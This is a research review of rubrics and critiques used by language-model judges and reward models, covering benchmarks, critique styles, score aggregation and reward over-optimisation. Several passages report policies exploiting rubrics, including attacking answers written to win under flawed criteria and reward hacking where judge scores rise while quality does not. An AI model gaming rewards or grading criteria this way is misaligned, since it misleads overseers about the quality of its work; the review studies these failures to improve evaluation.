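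Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges are held back mainly by their inability to write the right criteria. This is convincing for chat. Another possible explanation for mathematics and science is that an annotator who knows the solution can put part of it into a criterion, such as "subtracts the multiples of 12", so that the human rubric works partly as a reference answer.

DeepSeek-V3.2's results by subject fit this explanation. On chat, its own rubrics raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 61.3%, and human rubrics raised it to 79.7%. On STEM questions, its own rubrics barely changed its accuracy (56.0% without them, 55.6% with them), but human rubrics raised it to 89.2%, so the model could apply good criteria when it was given them.

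Zhang and colleagues also matched the criteria generated by five methods against the human ones. Depending on the method, the generated lists contained 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria had no human counterpart. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that term is too strong because a criterion can be valid without being essential. Even the method with the longest lists, at about 15 criteria per question, missed more than half of the human criteria.

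In one example of a false criterion, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated criteria instead require correct arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes. Using the generated criteria, the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate.

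Even with the human rubric, judges got about 15% or more of the pairs wrong. Some of these errors may come from pairs in which the better answer is debatable. In other cases, the judge identified a violation but ignored it. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a fragment, but chose it for its better explanation. For another pair, the judge found that neither answer named a real NFL quarterback, as the rubric required, and chose the one that met more of the other criteria.

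In a third case, two answers about hydration both met every criterion, and the judge made up a new criterion to decide between them. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure to apply a correct rubric. The rubric is at least as much at fault, because it gave no basis for choosing between the answers.

### Criteria written without seeing the answers

On less adversarial benchmarks, generated criteria can make a judge perform worse than it would without them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with and without criteria that a model wrote from the question alone. One of the judges, Rubric-ARM, consists of two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, one to write the rubric and one to judge.

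| Judge | Rubric writer | RewardBench, without → with rubric | RewardBench 2, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric-ARM | 85.46% → 79.37% | 62.01% → 60.79% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 82.39% → 78.01% | 57.04% → 50.63% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.39% → 82.72% | 57.04% → 57.01% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.66% → 88.00% | 68.27% → 68.69% |

Rubric-ARM loses six points on RewardBench when it uses the rubrics it was trained to use. With a stronger rubric writer, Qwen3-8B no longer loses points, but it gains almost none.

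Yue and colleagues took 200 of Qwen3-8B's wrong verdicts from each subject area of RewardBench 2 and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify the faults in the rubrics. The most common were missing criteria (34.2%) and misaligned or rigid ones (24.1%). These shares are uncertain because the model's labels may be wrong. In Aich and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model used the label "misaligned" far too often and was right only a third of the time. Yue and colleagues also looked only at wrong verdicts, so the figures don't show how often a judge reaches the right verdict despite a missing criterion.

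They say this happens because a model that sees only the question can't know what will separate the answers, so it leaves out the decisive point or fills the list with surface requirements that don't fit the answers it later gets. In the counting problem, someone who had seen both 33 and 37 would know to ask about the overlap.

Shen and colleagues' results support this. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with a correct answer, GPT-4o scored 55.6% without a rubric and only 42.9% with criteria that it wrote from the question alone. When it also saw eight sample answers while writing the criteria, it scored 66.8%. For Llama-3.1-405B, the three figures were 57.4%, 41.5% and 56.0%. Seeing sample answers therefore raised GPT-4o's score above its no-rubric level and brought Llama's nearly back to its own. The drop below 50% may come partly from ties, since two answers that meet the same yes-or-no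 criteria receive the same total.

However, RubricBench's annotators also wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, and their rubrics helped greatly. A person who knows where a problem is difficult can anticipate what will separate the answers. If a model lacks this knowledge, sample answers may partly make up for it, because disagreements among them show where the difficulty is.

Sample answers may also reveal the solution. Four of Shen and colleagues' eight samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and a criterion based on a correct sample would work like a reference answer. Seeing the answers is not always enough, however. DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers it is about to judge, yet its principles added only 1.6 points on PPE Correctness.

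### Questions that the evidence can't answer

The savings question had no correct figure, and the generated criteria demanded one anyway. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built a benchmark of 169 such tasks. Each contains a few documents and a question that demands a conclusion the documents don't support, so an honest answer has to say that the conclusion isn't available. A hidden certificate lists what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

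1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. The prompt doesn't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest answer from 0 to 100.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate.

A rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one. Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. The exploitation rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks it ranged from 36% to 98%, but these figures are inflated because the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of three reference models had already failed.

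Rubrics taken directly from the certificates were not exploited on any of the 45 hard tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fourth step uses the same certificates to decide whether an answer is honest.

In one task, the answer must be a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report that no prevention trials exist. Citing the lack of trials, a Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 20 of 100 points for the answer "0.0%". This criterion is false because a lack of trials doesn't show that the probability is zero. The attacking answer gave 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

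In rubrics written by three Claude models, the error rate was 52% to 60% on tasks with insufficient evidence, 16% to 24% on tasks with conflicting sources, and zero on tasks where the documents directly contradicted the question's premise. The models seem to write adequate criteria when the documents state the problem outright, and to fail more often when they have to notice that something is missing.

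Explicitly telling the models to reward faithful handling of the evidence helped only partly. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the rate on the hard tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, though the second drop could be due to chance.

All these rates depend on the model that checks the answers in the fourth step. Qin and colleagues changed only this model and kept 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed. The rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-Sol. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that the fault exists than of how common it is.

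The attack is also a harsh test. In a small experiment with no attack, a Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the system selected the answer that scored highest under a generated rubric. The selected answer was honest on all 13 tasks where at least one of the five was honest. Generated criteria may be good enough to choose among ordinary answers but fail against answers written to exploit them. The answers of a policy in reinforcement learning probably fall in between, since nobody tells the policy to exploit the rubric but training favors whatever scores well.

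### Tasks on which generated criteria help

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average scores in *Beyond Rubrics* barely changed with its own criteria, but the results by subject differ widely.

| Subject | Without rubric | With own rubric | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 45.0% | 56.7% | +11.7 |
| Mathematics | 70.7% | 73.5% | +2.8 |
| Difficult chat comparisons | 80.1% | 82.0% | +2.0 |
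| Reasoning (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 95.4% | −0.1 |
| Factuality | 69.1% | 65.0% | −4.1 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 68.0% | 60.9% | −7.1 |

The largest gain is on precise instruction following, where the question already contains the criteria. If a user asks for fewer than 100 words, the judge only has to turn that limit into a checklist item. A factual question doesn't indicate which claims are likely to be false, so the judge has to supply the decisive criterion from its own knowledge. The gain in mathematics goes against this pattern, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

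The strongest evidence for generated criteria on hard questions comes from Shen and colleagues. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts from criteria written with the eight sample answers in view. If more than two samples meet a criterion, a model splits it into finer ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The method then drops duplicates and any criterion that favors answers from Llama-3-8B over answers from GPT-4o. This last filter is used in place of labels, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better.

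On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the refined criteria raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3% and Llama-3.1-405B's from 57.4% to 64.8%. The gains on users' preference votes in PPE were smaller, at 6.6 and 4.0 points. Generated criteria can therefore help on complex reasoning tasks. But the method needs several other answers to the same question, and if most of them share an error, it has no way to detect that error.

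*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models tend to write generic, under-specified criteria when they have no examples, and that judges choose good answers more often when the model writing the criteria first sees rubrics for related questions. Human-written criteria for the individual question still work better.

Using a fixed list of criteria for each subject would avoid writing new ones for every question. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that this can't work everywhere. For any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that is uncorrelated with the set's scores. The proof doesn't show that developers are likely to encounter such a measure in practice.

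Yue and colleagues' method, Eval-Skill, uses fixed guidance. It writes several candidate sets of instructions for a subject, tries them on 100 labelled cases and keeps the best. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average on RewardBench 2 from 68.3% to 86.8%, and its accuracy on mathematics from 70.7% to 84.7%. Eval-Skill also uses labels to filter the guidance, but once per subject instead of once per question.

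Part of this gain may come from fitting the instructions to a particular benchmark, since the labelled cases and the test questions come from the same source. Instructions developed for one subject also transferred poorly to some others. Those selected on RewardBench 2's questions about staying on topic lowered accuracy on its factual questions by 21 points. On JudgeBench, where one set of instructions had to cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the method helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B.

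## Covering more criteria or checking the solution

Even with a good list of criteria, the judge has to check whether an answer meets them. It does this in the critique, which a developer can lengthen by having the judge assess the answers on more criteria (a breadth critique) or work through the problem and compare the answers with its working (a depth critique).

The flawed solution to the counting problem adds the 25 multiples of 4 and the 16 multiples of 6, then subtracts the 4 multiples of 24 to get 37. A breadth critique might note that the solution uses a suitable method, subtracts an overlap, explains each step, contains no padding and ends in a clear result. These remarks are all true, and adding more like them would only raise the solution's score. A depth critique would first establish that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12. There are 8 of these up to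 100, so the correct count is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The critique can then identify the error, which is that the solution subtracts the multiples of 24 instead of the multiples of 12.

Checking a solution in depth can also make the judgment worse. A judge that repeats the mistake of multiplying 4 by 6 will get 37, accept the flawed solution and reject the correct one. A breadth critique that misses the error would more likely give the two solutions similar scores.

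### How Mix-GRM builds the two kinds of critique

Zhang and colleagues compared breadth and depth directly in *Beyond Length Scaling*, published in March 2026, using a family of judges called Mix-GRM. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, write the training critiques in three steps:

1. The model writes ordinary critiques of a pair of answers and splits each into units. A unit consists of a principle, a judgment on that principle and a sub-verdict for one of the answers. A critique usually yields three to five units.
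2. For a breadth critique, the model pools the units from two independent critiques, merges duplicates and drops the rarest principles.
3. For a depth critique, the model first solves the task itself. It then keeps at most three principles, discards the old judgments on them and writes new ones based on its solution.

Both recipes have a weakness on hard problems. If the remark that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 appears in only one of the pooled critiques, the merge may drop it as rare. The depth recipe prompts the model to treat its own solution as the "ultimate ground truth", although nobody has checked it.

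The judges are versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues trained them on about 30,000 labelled pairs. Nearly half come from HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons on general chat, science, code and multilingual tasks, and the rest cover code, mathematics, safety and instruction following in equal parts. The team used 9,000 pairs for supervised training on the written critiques and 21,000 for reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge only for the right verdict.

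They trained four judges this way. The plain judge learned from ordinary critiques, the breadth judge only from breadth critiques and the depth judge only from depth critiques. The mixed judge, which is Mix-GRM itself, learned from breadth critiques on preference tasks and depth critiques on tasks with a correct answer.

The five benchmarks were RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RMB, PPE and RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge notices small differences in content when the style of the answers varies. Zhang and colleagues sorted the tasks into preference and correctness and averaged the results over the five benchmarks. The sorting is debatable in places. For example, they put IFEval under preference, although a program can check whether an answer follows its instructions.

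| Judge | Preference, supervised | Correctness, supervised | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

### How clean the division is

Zhang and colleagues conclude that covering more criteria (breadth) suits preference tasks, checking the solution (depth) suits correctness tasks, and using the wrong approach for the task makes the judge worse. The supervised results fit this. Compared with the plain judge, breadth gains 1.1 points on preference and loses 2.0 on correctness, while depth loses 2.3 on preference and gains 0.6 on correctness.

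The 0.6-point gain is weak support, however, since random variation in training could easily produce it. It is also an average of large changes in opposite directions. The depth judge gained 3.9 points on RewardBench's correctness tasks and more than 5 on PPE's, but lost 5.3 on RMB's, which are all coding tasks.

After reinforcement learning, the depth judge catches up with the breadth judge on preference, at 71.0% each, and still leads it by 6.2 points on correctness. For a developer who could use only one kind of critique, depth is therefore the better choice for both. The mixed judge beats the depth judge by only 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness.

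The finding that breadth harms correctness is more robust. Reinforcement learning added 4.2 points to the plain judge's correctness score and only 1.3 to the breadth judge's, which left the breadth judge almost five points behind. The results by task, all after reinforcement learning, show where the breadth judge falls behind.

| Task | Plain | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 86.4% | 69.3% | 89.0% |
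| Mathematics (PPE) | 84.1% | 75.2% | 86.5% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 78.1% | 70.6% | 81.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.6% | 61.7% | 67.0% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 62.0% | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54.3% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 93.2% | 96.3% | 94.6% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP-Plus) | 50.5% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

Breadth lowers scores most in mathematics, by 17 points on RewardBench. Its results on code are mixed, and the breadth judge is the best of the three on RewardBench's programs. Depth raises scores by two to three points in mathematics and general knowledge, but doesn't help on factuality. On GPQA all three judges score close to chance, probably because an 8-billion-parameter model can't solve most of these questions and so gains little from trying. Short Python programs are also difficult to judge. Even when a judge has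 written a correct program of its own, that doesn't establish whether a different program works.

Depth's advantage doesn't come from longer critiques, which average 702 tokens (word fragments), compared with 824 for breadth. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how their content differs. A chemistry question asks which of several reactions is most likely to occur. One answer correctly picks zinc displacing silver. The other wrongly picks magnesium displacing potassium, which is the more reactive metal. The breadth critique credited the wrong answer with going through all the options and giving more detail. The depth critique solved the question first, arrived at zinc and silver, and chose the right answer.

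In another example, a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one of the two answers was in English. The depth critique focused so heavily on the political history that it wrongly preferred the English answer, while the breadth critique included the language as a criterion. Both examples only illustrate the claim and don't show how often either failure occurs.

The harm from breadth may also depend on how the developer selects the criteria. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues pooled four critiques instead of two and kept only the ten most frequent principles. The resulting judge scored 71.8% on preference and apparently 72.7% on correctness after supervised training, slightly above the plain judge's 72.2%. Covering more criteria this way adds little to correctness but doesn't necessarily reduce it.

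Zhang and colleagues find further evidence for the division in how the mixed judge chose between the two styles. Its critiques had the intended structure for the task in 73% of cases after supervised training, and in 95% after reinforcement learning, which rewarded only verdicts. They take this to mean that the model discovered the better style for each kind of task. But the initial training data already paired styles with tasks in this way, so reinforcement learning may only have strengthened a habit that already led to fairly good verdicts. A stronger test would start from a random pairing and see whether the same division emerges.

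The mixed judge helped more with selecting answers than with training. When it chose among ten answers by Llama-3.1-8B to each competition mathematics problem, it picked a correct one 43.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for FARE-8B. Training a policy on the mixed judge's preferences raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 45.0% to 46.4%, while training on other judges' preferences raised it to between 45.6% and 45.9%.

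### Depending on the judge's own solution

The same division appeared a year earlier in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which instructs the judge to classify each task as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria and applies them. For reasoning, it solves the problem before it looks for errors in the answers. The largest RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, reached 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code on RM-Bench, where the previous best scores were about 73% and 63%. These gains can't all come from the instruction to solve first, because this judge started from a model that already had extensive training in reasoning.

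RM-R1's prompt classifies "factual conversation" as chat, so the judge may apply general criteria to a factual question without first answering it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 judged competition mathematics and short Python programs better than Mix-GRM did, but scored 28.3% and 42.6% on factuality, compared with 65.8% for Mix-GRM. The classification may contribute to the low factuality scores, though the models may also have less factual knowledge.

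When a judge solves the problem first, its verdict depends more on its own ability to solve it. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 21 tasks and measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it. The correlation was weak under ordinary judging, but rose by 0.35 on average when the judge used its own answer as a reference. Solving first therefore helps a judge that usually solves the problem but hurts one that usually doesn't.

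### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

All the scores so far measure how often a judge's verdict is right, but a judge can reach the right verdict by a shortcut. Liu and colleagues saw this when their prompt named the better answer. Chen and colleagues used similar hints to train some versions of RM-R1. They asked a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain why the preferred answer was better, and trained the judge on these explanations.

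Discarding critiques with wrong verdicts seems to do little about the problem. Mix-GRM reached 69.8% after supervised training without this filter and 70.1% with it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as robustness to noise, but it would also make sense if the verdict were a poor indicator of the critique's quality.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why luck matters more in judging than in solving. An open mathematical problem has countless possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom ends at the right one. A judge that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts. Suppose it either finds the real difference between the answers and chooses correctly, or flips a coin. If its accuracy is a, the share of its correct verdicts that it owes to luck is

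(1 − a) / a.

If a judge flips a coin between two answers only when it can't tell which is correct, a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses at 75% accuracy. At 59.8%, DeepSeek-GRM's score on PPE Correctness, about two thirds are. A real judge's preference for tidy layout has the same effect as the coin flip if the tidier answer is correct half the time.

Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with those of human annotators on pairs from HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed for 26.1% of correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained by rewarding only its verdicts. When the researchers had models solve mathematical problems, the models very rarely gave right answers with invalid reasoning.

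In one of their examples, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge writes that both answers are factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The judge's verdict is right, but its critique is wrong about the second answer's accuracy, which decides the comparison.

In these figures, a critique counts as flawed if its main points differ too much from the human ones, so some "flawed" critiques may be sound. The comparison seems reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made it, matched hand-made labels about nine times in ten on a test set of 49 critiques. Without a human critique to compare with, it was right on only 36 of the 49, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 13. Asking a language model directly whether a critique is correct is therefore a poor check, though 49 critiques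 is a small sample.

Judges can also reach correct verdicts by luck when they have help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges that read an exchange between a model proposing an answer and a model criticising it. For one weak pairing of Qwen models, reviewers considered 30% to 75% of the correct rejections lucky because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. Some judges repeated a debater's claim as if they had checked it. Stronger models worked out or evaluated the answer themselves in nearly every correct verdict.

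### Grading the reasons

A critique can also contain some good reasons and miss others. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human annotators' explanations into separate reasons and had each of 19 models list its five most important reasons before its verdict. Another model then matched the two lists one to one, so that a vague remark could not count for several human reasons. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that each model listed.

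Even the best models reached only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found only about half as many of the human reasons. In one case, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3-mini preferred the second answer partly because it was headed "Under 100 Characters". o3 chose the same answer, but on the grounds that the first exceeded the limit. Like the flawed counting solution with its subtracted overlap, an answer that only claimed to meet the limit would have satisfied o3-mini.

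A critique can score low on this measure and still be sound, since a model may find valid reasons that the annotators didn't mention. But in the advertisement case, o3-mini praised the use of emoji and found none of the annotators' four reasons.

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, although its verdict reward during training was almost as high as that of a judge also rewarded for its reasons. It increasingly replaced specific evidence with general statements, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

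To fix this, the researchers multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons received no reward. Rationale consistency rose to 37.2%. Compared with training on verdicts alone, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Part of the gain may come simply from the additional information in the human explanations. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own critique.

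Sounder critiques also helped the policy, mainly on creative writing. The researchers trained a policy with each of the two larger judges. On creative writing tasks, the policy scored 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the other judge. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

Human explanations are expensive, so other methods try to do without them. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) samples several critiques with the right verdict and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the average probability the model itself assigns to the words in the critique multiplied by the average for the words in the verdict. This score measures the model's confidence, and a stock phrase such as "the first answer is clearer and better organised" is highly probable whether or not it is relevant. Training the base model on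 the selected critiques raised its RewardBench score from 90.43% to 92.11%, but the model that wrote the critiques, trained only on verdicts, already scored 91.98%.

A more direct approach comes from Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*. They object that a critique can resemble a human explanation and still rest on unsupported claims, or differ from it and be valid. Their method, DeCert, breaks a critique into separate claims and gives it three scores between 0 and 1:

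- **Soundness** measures whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage** measures how many of the important differences between the answers the critique addresses. A language model lists these differences beforehand, without seeing the critique.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if every open question went the other way.

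The overall quality is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a critique that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. In the counting problem, a critique that prefers the layout of the correct solution could be sound, since the layout may be better. It would still score low on coverage and decision support, because it doesn't show which count is right.

Sun and colleagues then trained judges to prefer the better of two critiques, including about 3,000 pairs in which both critiques reached the same correct verdict. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 52.0%, from 48.3% with training on verdicts alone. Accuracy on code rose by 7 points, but accuracy on mathematics stayed at 64.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on mathematics fell from 53.6% to 51.8%.

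The coverage score may be part of the reason, because it depends on a model's list of what matters. If that list also leaves out the multiples of 12, a critique that omits them loses no points.

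## Combining criteria into a score and training on it

The judge's critique gives a mark for each criterion, but training requires a single number, usually a weighted sum of the marks. Suppose the weights are 40% for correctness, 30% for explanation, 20% for organisation and 10% for tone. A wrong answer gets 3 out of 10 for correctness and 9 for everything else, while a right but terse answer gets 10 for correctness and 4 for everything else. The wrong answer scores 6.6 and the right one 6.4.

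Wrong answer: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6

Right answer: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

The wrong answer wins, even though the judge noticed the error and correctness has the largest weight.

### When style outweighs an error

Let w be the weight on correctness and C the right answer's lead on correctness, which is 7 points here. Let D be the wrong answer's lead in the weighted average of the other criteria, which is 5 points. The wrong answer wins whenever

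(1 − w) × D > w × C.

Raising w to 42% would reverse the result in this example. But on a scale from 1 to 10, D can be as large as 9, so correctness needs more than 56% of the weight before a 7-point lead always decides the result. If the correctness scores differ by only one point, such as 9 against 8, correctness needs more than 90% of the weight, and the other criteria then hardly count.

Sums of yes-or-no criteria have the same weakness. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies on scores of this form:

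r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

One of their science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. Naming the right solvent is one of the essential criteria, so an answer that named the wrong solvent but met everything else would score 4.3 / 5.3, or 81%. If the mistake also made it fail the criterion on chemical properties, it would still score 68%. An answer that met both essential criteria and avoided the pitfall, but met no other criteria, would score 55%.

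### Making correctness a gate

A developer can instead make correctness a gate. An answer that fails it scores zero, or at least ranks below every answer that passes, and the other criteria only rank the answers that pass. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites research on the more general problem that a plain sum treats criteria as independent, although some deserve credit only if others are met. With a plain sum, for example, a clear explanation of a wrong result still gets the points for clarity.

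Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, use a version of the gate. Their rubrics contain hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, and principles, which the judge grades from 0 to 100. If an answer meets h hard rules and receives grades g₁ to gₘ on m principles, its score is

S = h + (g₁ + … + gₘ) / (101 × m).

The second term is always below 1, so no amount of style makes up for a broken hard rule. But meeting one hard rule can still make up for breaking another. An answer with the wrong result that keeps to the word limit and the required format scores at least 2, while a correct answer that breaks both rules scores less than 2.

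A gate also depends entirely on the judge's assessment of correctness. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One response contains 16 and the other 13. Rubric-ARM, the pair of 8-billion-parameter models described earlier, wrote the right hard rule but chose the response with 13 in all six comparisons. In one critique, it claimed that only this response met the rule. Liu and Wang's judge counted the letters with a short program and was right all six times. But a program can't settle most questions about whether an argument is sound.

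When the judge misjudges correctness, a gate can do more damage than a sum. For example, a judge might accept 75% of right answers but reject only 25% of wrong ones. If the wrong answer is better on every other criterion, as in the opening example, it wins whenever the judge accepts it, which is 75% of the time. The right answer wins only if the judge accepts it and rejects the wrong one, which happens 19% of the time if the two judgments are independent. In the remaining cases, both score zero.

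Training the rubric writer can also weaken the gate. Liu and Wang rewarded their rubric writer only when its criteria led the judge to score the preferred answer strictly higher, so it received no reward for ties, which hard rules often produce. On instruction-following tasks, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53% as graded principles replaced them. The new rubrics also agreed less with those of human experts, which included requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Accuracy on the same tasks hardly changed (61.0% before, 62.1% after), so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the shift.

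### A physics policy rewarded for principles and units

*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) records what happens to each criterion when a policy trains on a weighted sum of them. The researchers trained Gemma 4 E2B and the 7-billion-parameter Molmo 2, two small models that take images as well as text, on about 2,000 illustrated physics problems. A much larger model, GPT-oss 120B, graded each answer three times with the correct solution in its prompt, so any inability of the judge to solve the problems itself is unlikely to explain the results.

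The score was

0.50 × correctness + 0.15 × principle + 0.15 × reasoning + 0.10 × unit + 0.08 × format,

with a 40% cut if the answer contained no valid reasoning and a small penalty for length. "Principle" means that the answer applied the right physical law. A wrong answer with the right law, unit and format and half marks for reasoning would get about 0.4 out of a possible 0.98.

The table compares the average marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, for answers in the required format during the first ten and last ten training steps.

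| Criterion | Molmo 2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Unit | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 0.38 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.55 |
| Correctness | about 0.06 throughout | 0.26 → 0.14 |

Both policies got better at naming the law and the unit, but neither gave more correct answers by this measure. Gemma 4's fall should be interpreted cautiously, because its accuracy on separate test problems rose from 4.7% to 17.8%. The table excludes answers in the wrong format, so the early figure may come from an unusually good subset. However, the test gain may overstate the improvement, because the untrained model had to answer without showing any reasoning.

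The rubric's extra criteria did not improve accuracy for either model over a simpler reward for format and correctness alone, which is the fairer comparison. Gemma 4 reached 18.3% with the simpler reward, about the same as with the full rubric. Molmo 2 reached 8.5% with the simpler reward and 4.9% with the rubric, below its 5.7% before training, although its results with the rubric varied widely between runs.

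To find out why, Lilienthal and colleagues broke down the differences in reward. GRPO compared answers in groups of eight. Only 7% of Molmo 2's answers and 17% of Gemma 4's were even partly correct, so in most groups all eight answers got the same mark for correctness. Rewarding correctness alone would have given the policy something to learn from in 28% of Molmo 2's groups and 39% of Gemma 4's. With the full rubric, the figures were 89% and 95%.

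| Source of the differences in reward within groups | Molmo 2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 52% | 63% |
| Principle and unit | 28% | 19% |
| Reasoning | 16% | 15% |

Correctness was the largest source, but these shares probably understate the influence of the other criteria. GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation, so when no answer is correct, minor criteria can produce advantages as large as those from correctness. If four of the eight answers are right and all else is equal, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are wrong and differ only in that four have the right unit, they are also +1 and −1, although the unit has only a fifth of the weight.

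This would do little harm if the minor criteria correlated with correctness. But when Molmo 2 applied the right principle, its answer was at least partly correct only 8% of the time, and Gemma 4's only 19% of the time. The marks for reasoning correlated much more strongly with correctness (0.64 and 0.72). These correlations may be inflated because the judge gave both marks in the same response.

A strict gate on correctness wouldn't have solved the problem. It would have removed most of the training signal, including the misleading part, because when all eight answers in a group fail, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

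### When the score rises and quality doesn't

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising during training while real quality levels off or falls. Training reinforces high-scoring answers, so those that the judge overrates become more common.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

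| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

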